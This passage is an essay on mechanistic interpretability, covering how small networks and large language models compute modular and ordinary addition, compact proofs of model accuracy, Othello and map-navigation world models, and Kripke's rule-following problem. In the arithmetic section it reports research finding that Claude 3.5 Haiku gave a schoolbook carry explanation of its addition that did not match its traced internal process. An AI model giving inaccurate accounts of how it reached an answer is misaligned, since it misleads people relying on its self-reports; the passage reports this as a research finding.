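and it changes the score of each candidate $k$ in proportion to $\cos(2\pi f(k-s-t)/n)$. Suppose $n = 67$, $f = 11$, $s = 20$ and $t = 30$. The neuron is most active when the inputs are 20 and 30. It then raises the score of the right answer, 50, but it raises 44 and 56 almost as much, while it lowers 47 and 53 by nearly the maximum amount. So a neuron's near neighbours of the right answer needn't be close to it in the ordinary sense.

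McCracken and colleagues prove that such neurons activate only on approximate cosets. This result is weaker than it sounds, because an approximate coset can be any length. The wave in the example is positive for 33 of the 67 numbers, and all 33 count as one approximate coset. The theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption that neurons are sinusoidal. The account therefore depends on whether real neurons fit that assumption, and on whether a few such waves can single out one answer.

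### From graded scores to exact answers

If a network has learned $m$ frequencies $f_1, \dots, f_m$ and gives them equal weight, McCracken and colleagues model its score for $k$ as

$$h(k) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \cos\frac{2\pi f_\ell(k-a-b)}{n}.$$

The right answer scores $m$. With $n = 113$ and a single frequency of 1, the answers on either side of it score $\cos(2\pi/113) \approx 0.9985$, so its margin over the next-highest score is only about 0.0015. Because 113 is prime, any other single frequency gives the same margin, but different answers have the next-highest score. With a frequency of 15, they are the answers 15 away from the right one, since 15 × 15 = 225 is one less than 2 × 113.

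If the network uses both frequencies, each one rules out the wrong answers that the other barely separates from the right one. The table shows how far a wrong answer's score falls below the right answer's.

| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 15 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.328 | 0.330 |
| 7 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.172 |
| 8 | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.172 |
| 15 | 0.328 | 0.0015 | 0.330 |

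For 100 + 50, frequency 1 barely separates 37 from 36 and 38, and frequency 15 barely separates it from 22 and 52. When the scores from the two frequencies are added, the next-highest totals after 37 belong to 29, 30, 44 and 45, and the margin is 0.172, more than 100 times as large as with either frequency alone. The network only adds up scores, whereas the exact theorem eliminates every number that isn't on both lists.

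McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many random frequencies a network needs. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every rival by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving a margin above 0.4. Raising the probability to 99% takes eight frequencies. Doubling $n$ adds about 0.6 to the required number of frequencies, which grows with the logarithm of $n$.

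The formula is presented as a theorem, but its proof is heuristic. The proof treats the frequencies as random points in a continuous space, and it replaces $1 - \cos x$ with $x^2/2$, which is slightly too large. The formula is better read as an estimate of how the number of frequencies grows than as a guarantee for a particular network.

Choosing the highest score turns these graded preferences into exact behaviour. If the margin is 0.4, the answer stays the same as long as every score is wrong by less than 0.2. Within that limit, the network gets all 12,769 sums right even if its neurons are imperfect cosines with uneven phases. With a single frequency, an error of 0.0008 in two scores could change the answer. The probabilities are still inexact, because a margin of 0.4 makes the right answer only about 1.5 times as probable as the next most probable one. Larger weights that multiply every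 score by 20 would raise the margin to 8 and the ratio to about 3,000.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show that even a perfectly regular version of such a network computes flawed scores for the possible answers, although the right one always scores highest. They assume that the network has neurons for every frequency, with evenly balanced phases, and that the neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU. Most of the noise from individual neurons then cancels exactly, leaving a peak at the right answer $a+b$ and smaller false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$. With $n = 23$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the scores, up to a common scale, are 10.5 for the right answer 8, 4.75 for 6 and 10, and −1 for everything else.

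Replacing ReLU with squaring is itself an idealisation, which He and colleagues tested by training a ReLU network with $n = 23$ and then changing the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares or absolute values, but fell to 4%, about chance level, without any non-linearity. So the exact form of ReLU doesn't affect the answers here, although some of its properties, including non-linearity, are essential.

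*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) instead uses idealised networks built from cosine waves, square waves or both. All three versions almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons goes to infinity. Like the infinite population in genetics, the infinite network removes the effects of chance, here in the neurons' phases.

A real network also has a limited range, as a calculator does. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that for a ReLU network to add $m$ numbers modulo $p$ exactly, its width must grow at least in proportion to $m/p$. As the inputs change from all zeros to all ones, one at a time, the right answer cycles repeatedly through all $p$ values. Each hidden neuron can add only one bend to the scores along this path, so a network with too few neurons gets some of the sums wrong.

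### How well the account fits

McCracken and colleagues trained ordinary networks (MLPs) and transformers with one to four layers, using many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They then replaced the neurons with fitted sine waves. For a large share of the settings, accuracy stayed at 100% in all ten networks trained from different random starts. Simple waves in $a$ and $b$ were enough in the first layer, but later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a + b$.

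The fit improves as networks get wider. In one-layer networks with $n = 59$, some neurons had a noticeable secondary frequency at a width of 512, but this faded as the width rose to about 16,000. As predicted, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of $n$, for prime and composite values of $n$ up to 4,999 in MLPs and 4,013 in transformers.

MLPs with one hidden layer that receive the numbers directly, rather than as learned vectors, are a clear exception to the logarithmic growth. They learn roughly $n/2$ frequencies. Adding a second hidden layer or learned vectors reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

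The link to the Chinese remainder theorem is also uncertain. If networks were approximating the theorem, they might use exact cosets more often than approximate ones where exact ones exist. They did so with $n = 66$, but across 100,000 MLPs with $n = 91$, all frequencies were about equally common, as they were with $n = 89$, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues take this as evidence that exact and approximate cosets play the same role. One would also expect this result if the networks simply added waves and the factors of $n$ hardly mattered.

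In about a quarter of the runs with $n = 91$, some "fine-tuning" neurons combined several frequencies. In one network that McCracken and colleagues examined, removing a whole cluster of these neurons had little effect on accuracy. The loss also stayed stable when they randomly rescaled all the weights attached to a cluster, typically by 20% to 25%.

This tolerance makes accuracy a weak test of whether an explanation is complete. If a network still gets every sum right after someone replaces its neurons with sine waves, whatever the waves left out was too small to change which answer scored highest. What was left out may still have a systematic structure, like the doubled frequencies that Yip and colleagues found.

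### Proofs built from explanations

A stricter test of an explanation is to use it to prove something about the network. Running the network on every input can prove its accuracy, but this requires no understanding and is impractical for larger problems. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs that use an explanation of the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

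Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the head gives 53% of its attention to 50 and 47% to the three 49s. Copying this mixture favours 50 only slightly, but the model still answers correctly if the rest of the network disturbs the scores by less than that margin.

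In a proof, anything the explanation doesn't cover has to be assumed to take its worst possible value. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. They tried 102 proof strategies, which differ in how much of the explanation they use. The table gives average results for some of them.

| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
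| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, but with cruder worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof relies on a mathematical property of this architecture. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from the same numbers. The third proof saves more work by treating all sufficiently small numbers together and assuming the worst case for them. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees.

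The last two rows differ only in how they combine worst cases. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on $y$, which is 0 or 1. One contributes 0 when $y = 0$ and 10 when $y = 1$, and the other does the opposite, so their sum is always 10. A proof that takes the minimum of each part separately guarantees only 0, because the two minimums occur at different values of $y$. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before taking the minimums.

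More accurate explanations also gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length. One step in the proofs replaces a table of attention scores with a simpler table that varies only with the size of the number attended to. The closer a network's real table was to this form, the higher the guaranteed accuracy tended to be. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports a similar finding from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024). For networks that learn group operations, such as modular addition, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof.

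A strong guarantee from a short proof is good evidence for an explanation, but a weak guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. It may only mean that nobody has found an efficient way to use the explanation in a proof. The networks in the third row are right 99.9% of the time, and most of the gap between that and the guaranteed 70.2% comes from the proof assuming bad combinations that don't occur.

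Yip and colleagues applied the method to modular addition. They explain the pizza network's neurons as a way of computing an integral. If $s$ is the angle of $a + b$ and $u$ is the angle of a candidate answer, then

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{s}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(u+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(s-u).$$

The right-hand side is the clock score, up to a constant. The pizza's extra factor is the same for every neuron of a given frequency, so it stays outside the integral. Each neuron has its own phase $\varphi$ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The rectangles add up to exactly the integral only with infinitely many neurons, but the network has 512, divided among four main frequencies.

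Yip and colleagues checked every input and found that the sum of rectangles differed from the integral by 3% to 5% on average. They also bounded the error without running the network on every pair of inputs, in time proportional to the number of neurons and possible answers. These bounds, between 48% and 70%, are informative because anything below 100% rules out some possibilities, but they are at least ten times the real error. The proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that the errors never cancel. In the real network, too many rectangles in one place often make up for too few in the next, and Yip and colleagues had no quick way to prove how much.

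They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of these, each relevant neuron's input and output frequencies matched. They then examined cases from those 100 networks, each case being one frequency in one network. In 82% of the cases, the actual errors were all below 10%. The median error bound for these cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a simpler bound that didn't use the integral.

### Why small errors weaken the proofs

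The problem gets worse when errors pass through several parts. In the networks that find a maximum, the table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Its main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a simplified table is very accurate. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the four matrices separately and assumed that their errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying the matrices out would restore the guarantee, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work.

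*Interactions between crosscoder features* has a general formula for how such bounds grow from layer to layer. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ bounds the error after one layer, the next layer can magnify any difference by at most $K$, and the explanation of that layer adds an error of at most $e$, then

$$\varepsilon_l = K\varepsilon_{l-1} + e.$$

With $K = 2$ and $e = 0.1$, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 102.3 after ten. The real error could be far smaller. If the layers didn't magnify errors and the ten errors had random signs, they would typically add up to about 0.3. But a proof can use this smaller estimate only if it shows why the errors don't all add in the same direction.

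Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation that a person could understand for why a network's small deviations from its algorithm are harmless. If so, the algorithm could be simple while the explanation is almost as long as the list of the network's weights. They call these deviations structureless, but some may have structure that researchers have not yet found. The doubled frequencies in the pizza networks, for example, looked like noise until Yip and colleagues found their pattern.

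Work from 2026 has extended proofs to larger or different networks, with more limited results. *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses crosscoders, which describe the activations of several layers as combinations of one shared set of features. In principle, a crosscoder can supply the explanation that a proof needs, so nobody has to write one by hand for each task. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

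Much of the error came from several features acting on the same neuron. Penalising this overlap during the crosscoder's training made the features easier to treat separately. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one middle layer, they preserved 63% of the full crosscoder's performance with the penalty and 10% without it.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing verification software to find circuits in vision models. The software proves that a circuit agrees with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs, even if the activations outside the circuit vary within set limits. The guarantee does not apply to inputs outside that region, whereas Gross and colleagues aimed to cover the whole task.

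Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst case. This would suit the networks in this section, whose errors mostly cancel. It would be less safe where errors tend to occur together, such as when features share directions and are often active at the same time.

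## Language models that seem to follow one algorithm but use many partial rules

Researchers can describe a small network trained only on modular addition as running one algorithm, with errors that mostly cancel. Large language models learn ordinary addition as a by-product of predicting text. The ones that researchers have examined internally seem to add using many partial rules, each of which narrows down the answer a little, although many models add well enough to suggest that they use the method children learn at school.

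### Arithmetic from partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic neither by following an algorithm nor by remembering answers. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =" that the models complete correctly. All four models represent each whole number up to some limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single token, so their input has no separate digits to add column by column.

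In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. To test this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations. They measured the right answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is a model with every component ablated. The circuit's faithfulness on this measure was 0.96. This differs from 96% accuracy, because the circuit gets a problem wrong even when the right answer's logit is just below the highest. About 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) in the later MLPs were enough for high faithfulness.

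Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the answers in that range. Others respond to a particular remainder or pattern of digits, or to two equal operands. To match neurons with such rules automatically, the researchers counted the problems each rule covers and selected the same number of problems on which the neuron was most active. For rules about the result, they also considered how much the neuron raised the right answer's logit. If at least 60% of the selected problems fitted the rule, they counted a match. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator, 91% matched at least one rule.

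A few partial rules can together pick out one answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule raises the logits of all answers from 150 to 180, a second raises those of answers ending in 8, and a third raises those of answers that leave remainder 4 when divided by 7. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy the first two rules, and only 158 satisfies all three. If each rule adds the same amount, 158 gets the highest total even though no rule computes the subtraction.

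When Nikankin and colleagues ablated all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, while accuracy on other problems fell less. The drop wasn't larger partly because other rules still supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, they also chose neurons separately for each problem, according to the rules that apply to it. Ablating 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, while ablating randomly chosen important neurons reduced it much less.

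The ablations are stronger evidence than the 91% figure. A neuron can match a rule even if up to 40% of its most active cases break it, and the researchers wrote their long list of possible rules after looking at the neurons. They acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. They also found that problems Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, but that those neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less in total. The model's errors therefore come more from weak or unreliable rules than from missing ones.

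### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, adds 36 and 59. Using a more interpretable but imperfect copy of the model, they found two paths that work in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", which activates one for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

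The estimate can be wrong by up to 4 without changing the answer, because the other numbers ending in 5 are at least 10 away from the right one. The tens digit comes from this estimate, and the trace contains no separate step for the carry.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. They explain that the model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic by a different process. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

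The table entry for 6 and 9 is a partial rule, but it is much more general than a remembered answer to one problem, because the model also uses it in prompts that don't look like sums. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

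The trace shows how the model handled one sum. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as successes, not as a representative sample. Still, the two paths look much like the rules for ranges and last digits that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models using a different method.

### Rules made of waves

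Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) give a more unified account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these models represent a number $a$ by its position on a line and on four circles, a combination they call a helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the position on the circle with period 10, for example, depends only on the last digit of $a$. The helix needs nine coordinates: $a$ itself, and a sine and a cosine for each circle.

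To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, they ran it on a sum with a different first number and replaced the model's internal state for that number with the helix for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 increase they got by using the original state itself. Using a general-purpose compression of the original state to nine coordinates raised the logit by 6.13. That compression did better than the helix on three other tasks, including whole-number division, so the helix isn't a complete account of how the model represents numbers.

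Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a + b$, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. The inputs to individual neurons look like sums of waves in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. Replacing the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance achieved with the real inputs.

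Much of the disagreement with Nikankin and colleagues is about the level of detail. A wave becomes a partial rule when a neuron responds only to its highest values. For a sum $s$, the wave $\cos(2\pi(s-8)/10)$ equals 1 if $s$ ends in 8 and is at most 0.81 otherwise. A neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi(s-8)}{10} - 0.9\right)$$

is therefore active only for sums that end in 8. Similarly, the wave $\cos(2\pi(s-65)/100)$ is above 0.58 for sums from 50 to 80 and from 150 to 180, and the linear part of the helix can separate these two ranges. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so one may have described the inputs to a set of neurons while the other described their outputs.

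They still disagree about whether these pieces form an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the model carries out the crucial step in the clock account, turning the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a + b$. Finding a helix for $a + b$ doesn't show which method the model uses, because any method of addition must represent the answer in some form before producing it. Many partial rules could build that helix together. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock could be one of several methods a model uses at once. They also found that the helix for $a + b$ had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models, than in the other two.

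The three studies of arithmetic all used models released in 2024 or earlier, so their findings may not hold for newer ones. Larger models may learn different methods, and the method also depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B, which gives each digit its own token, needs some further procedure to combine the digits.

### A board built from local rules

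Board games allow a clearer test, because the rules determine exactly what a model should keep track of. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves alone.

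A simple linear classifier, or probe, can read most of the board from Othello-GPT's activations. For each square, it predicts whether the square is empty, belongs to the player about to move, or belongs to the opponent. When researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads a different board, the model's predictions change to moves that are legal on that board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy from seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They also found that the models had learned very similar features.

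*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by jylin04, JackS, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, examines how OthelloGPT computes the state of the board. The model appears to use the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule gives the wrong answer if the piece on B4 or C4 did not change sides, and later layers then correct the mistake. The researchers' best guess was that the model combines many such rules, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

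The model also seems to use local patterns to decide which moves are legal. For 75% of the 1,036 disc patterns that make some move legal, the report identifies a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that is active almost exactly when that pattern, or another that allows the same move, is present. Ablating such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares are rarely available early in a game.

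But a list of local rules can still be an algorithm. A commenter on the report notes that an ordinary program for finding legal moves would check one square and direction after another. If a computer ran all these checks at once, they might look like a mass of unrelated local rules, even though a few lines of code generated them. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description can generate the whole set of rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* defines its candidate rules from one such description, based on how many discs must change sides in a given direction before reaching one of the other colour. If all of Othello-GPT's rules fitted such a template, "a bag of heuristics" and "an algorithm run in parallel" would describe the same thing.

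### Good directions from a bad map

Predicting legal moves may not require much knowledge of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that continues until all seven columns are full. A model that picks columns at random keeps no record of the game, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

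They therefore tested two other properties. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If the sequences lead to different positions and a continuation is possible from just one of them, the model should allow it only after the sequence that leads there. They tested transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some models trained on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random walks.

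| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with noise | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced one turn in ten with a random legal turn, and the model had to complete the route from there. Without these detours, at least 96% of each model's routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible.

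The low scores of the first two models may partly reflect their training. A model trained only on efficient routes may well give a legal but roundabout turn a very low probability, and the tests count any turn with a probability below 1% as rejected. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids such a threshold by testing models with adversarial sequences. Whatever the cause of the weakness, the detours show that it has practical consequences.

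Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the routes of the model that had done best on the tests, the one trained on random walks. Their procedure added real streets wherever it could and invented streets only when a route left no alternative. The resulting map included streets that passed over others and streets labelled north-west that ran east. For comparison, they added random errors to routes from the true map, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips in following a correct map don't explain the model's mistakes.

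Two Othello models both predicted legal moves well and allowed a probe to read the board, but they differed on the same tests. The model trained on championship games did badly at both grouping and distinguishing positions, while the one trained on synthetic games did well at both and played almost perfectly after detours. Variety in the training data may explain the difference, since synthetic games and random walks include many more unusual positions than expert games and efficient routes. Othello-GPT was also trained on random legal games, so a set of local rules may be enough for a coherent model of the board.

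### A different force law for each sample

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a model applies what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict planets' positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet, which in Newton's theory is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star and $r$ is the distance between them.

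The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When the predictions came from a simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

The original task may have been unfair, because the simulated planets didn't affect one another and were much lighter than their stars. A planet's mass therefore had almost no influence on its path, and the model couldn't have learned the mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and gave it two examples of the required output from each test orbit. The formula was now $m_1/e^r$, which is still wrong, although it does make the force weaken with distance,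 unlike $\cos(\cos(2.19m_1))$.

The results count against Newton's laws as a description of the model, but not against every simple description. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits accurately from their elliptical shape before anyone had a theory of force, and a model that continued ellipses would also predict them accurately. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only compare a model with a description that someone has already proposed.

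For Othello, they did test an alternative. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained models on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether the models extended the labels consistently. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves did no better than one without that training at giving identical boards the same label (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at distinguishing different boards (0.62 against 0.84). It tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers trained models to output the whole board, the models' incorrect boards often still had the right set of legal moves. The models seem to have learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move.

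### Approximate realisation or none

None of these models exactly matches the algorithm proposed for it, so an imperfect match alone can't show whether a model approximately carries out the algorithm or doesn't carry it out at all. The comparison with a randomly corrupted map suggests a better test, which is to add errors to the proposed algorithm at the model's error rate and see whether it then behaves like the model. The Manhattan model failed this test although nearly all its turns were legal.

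The pattern of errors in addition could provide a similar test. A schoolbook adder that sometimes fails to carry would give 36 + 59 = 85 instead of 95, and so would a model that combined the right last digit with an estimate of 88. But 32 + 53 involves no carry, so only a bad estimate could change its answer from 85 to 75 or 95. Errors of exactly ten on sums without a carry would therefore favour the two-path account.

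Unusual inputs are most informative when the algorithm should handle them. A calculator's failure on numbers with too many digits doesn't show that it can't add. But a detour in Manhattan uses the same streets as any other route, so a model with an accurate map should handle it.

Failure to transfer is harder to interpret, because further training may not draw on something the model already represents. For example, editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board changes the moves it predicts, so the model uses that representation for this task. Yet Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models made little use of the board when learning random labels. The description "it represents the board" may therefore hold for predicting moves but not for other tasks. The feature for 6 and 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku transferred much better, since it worked for journal dates as well as sums.

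Shared intermediate variables help show which steps of an algorithm a model carries out. If a model first works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves, changing one square of the represented board should affect every move whose legality depends on that square. A set of rules leading directly from past moves to legal ones would have no such shared variable to change. Othello-GPT passes this test well enough to count as an approximate realisation of "work out the board, then find the legal moves". This doesn't show that the model replays the game one move at a time, as a person would. As another commenter on the Othello report notes, that could take up to 60 sequential steps, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers.

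## When the system departs from the function: error or wrong description?

If a machine answers 85 when asked for 36 + 59, one can say that it adds and has made a mistake, or that it has correctly computed a different function, addition without carrying. The same choice comes up whenever a system only approximately fits its functional description.

### Competence and performance

*Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) separates competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations. A grammar describes the competence of an ideal speaker, who knows the language perfectly and never forgets, gets distracted or makes slips. Real speech contains false starts and changes of plan, so it is only indirect evidence of competence.

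Most people can't at first follow the phrase "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". The students recognised the boy, and the boy pointed out the man. English builds this phrase by the same rule as "the boy who the students recognized". Chomsky calls such constructions grammatical but not very acceptable. Changing the grammar to exclude them wouldn't work. Even a cap on how often a rule can apply would fail, because a sentence can be just as hard when several different rules apply once each. Limits on memory explain the difficulty better.

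A linguist could misuse the distinction between competence and performance by blaming performance for every fact that doesn't fit the grammar. This explanation is safer when researchers can remove the supposed interference and see what happens. Readers with a pencil and plenty of time can work out who pointed out whom, as we would expect if memory was the obstacle. If they still got it wrong, the fault would more likely be in the grammar.

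### Kripke's machine

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a sceptic who asks how you know that you have been adding all your life. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Your past answers then fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. The sceptic asks what fact about you makes 125, and not 5, the right answer to 68 + 57.

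Kripke applied the same argument to machines, and Burgess (2016) reconstructs it from a 1984 lecture in *Kripke on Functionalism*. A real machine has limited storage, so it can't add every pair of numbers correctly. Kripke argues that describing it as a copy of an ideal machine with unlimited storage doesn't solve the problem, because every physical copy is imperfect and eventually breaks down. The machine's actual dispositions therefore include its wrong answers, and they fit some other function better than they fit addition.

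Kripke's main point is that "malfunctioning" isn't a physical property. A machine malfunctions only relative to a program it is supposed to be running, so it doesn't help to reply that the machine would give the sum if it didn't malfunction. A machine that answers 5 to 68 + 57 may be a broken adder or a working quadder, and the answer 125 is just as ambiguous. A reader commenting on Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) pointed out that people design fuses to blow, so even a burnt-out circuit needn't be a fault.

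Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the problem as circular. To know which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by setting aside its breakdowns, but to know which events are breakdowns, we already have to know which function it computes. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual definition of physical computation can avoid this circularity.

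Other readers of Feser's post objected that an engineer could inspect the wiring. Inspection would show what the machine will do next, and perhaps that no part compares its inputs with 57, but not whether a stuck gear is a fault or part of the design. Part of the problem disappears when the task is finite, as in addition modulo 113, because someone can check every case. But if the machine gets one case wrong, we can still describe it either as adding with an error or as correctly computing a different function.

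### What could settle the function

Some philosophers appeal to what a system would do under better conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives Simon Blackburn's comparison with a fragile glass, which would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although no glass will ever get there. In the same way, a person might have a disposition to add numbers too large for any human to handle. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could stay as it is on Alpha Centauri, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. A person with such a brain would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean they have the potential to be world champion now.

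Jared Warren also tries to account for mistakes. He says a person means addition if they give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as they answer more questions. A situation is normal if nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with the person's thinking. This definition of normal doesn't mention arithmetic, so it seems to avoid circularity. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that someone who meant a function like quaddition, but kept getting it wrong, could also satisfy Warren's condition for meaning addition.

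For a machine, normal conditions might be a range of voltages and temperatures. A melted component would then count as a fault, but a trained network's errors would not. When a language model chooses the wrong name in a sentence, the computer has usually carried out every multiplication correctly, and repeating the calculation will give the same choice. A model that is wrong on about 1% of prompts will still be wrong on about 1% after a million of them. Appealing to idealised operating conditions therefore supports describing the network as correctly computing a slightly odd function.

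Another answer is that the designer's intentions determine whether a departure is an error or the description is wrong. This works well for a pocket calculator, whose engineers meant it to add, but not for a brain or a machine that, in Kripke's phrase, "just fell from the sky". Buechner argues that natural selection can't take the designer's place, because any program it could have favoured has an alternative with the same survival value.

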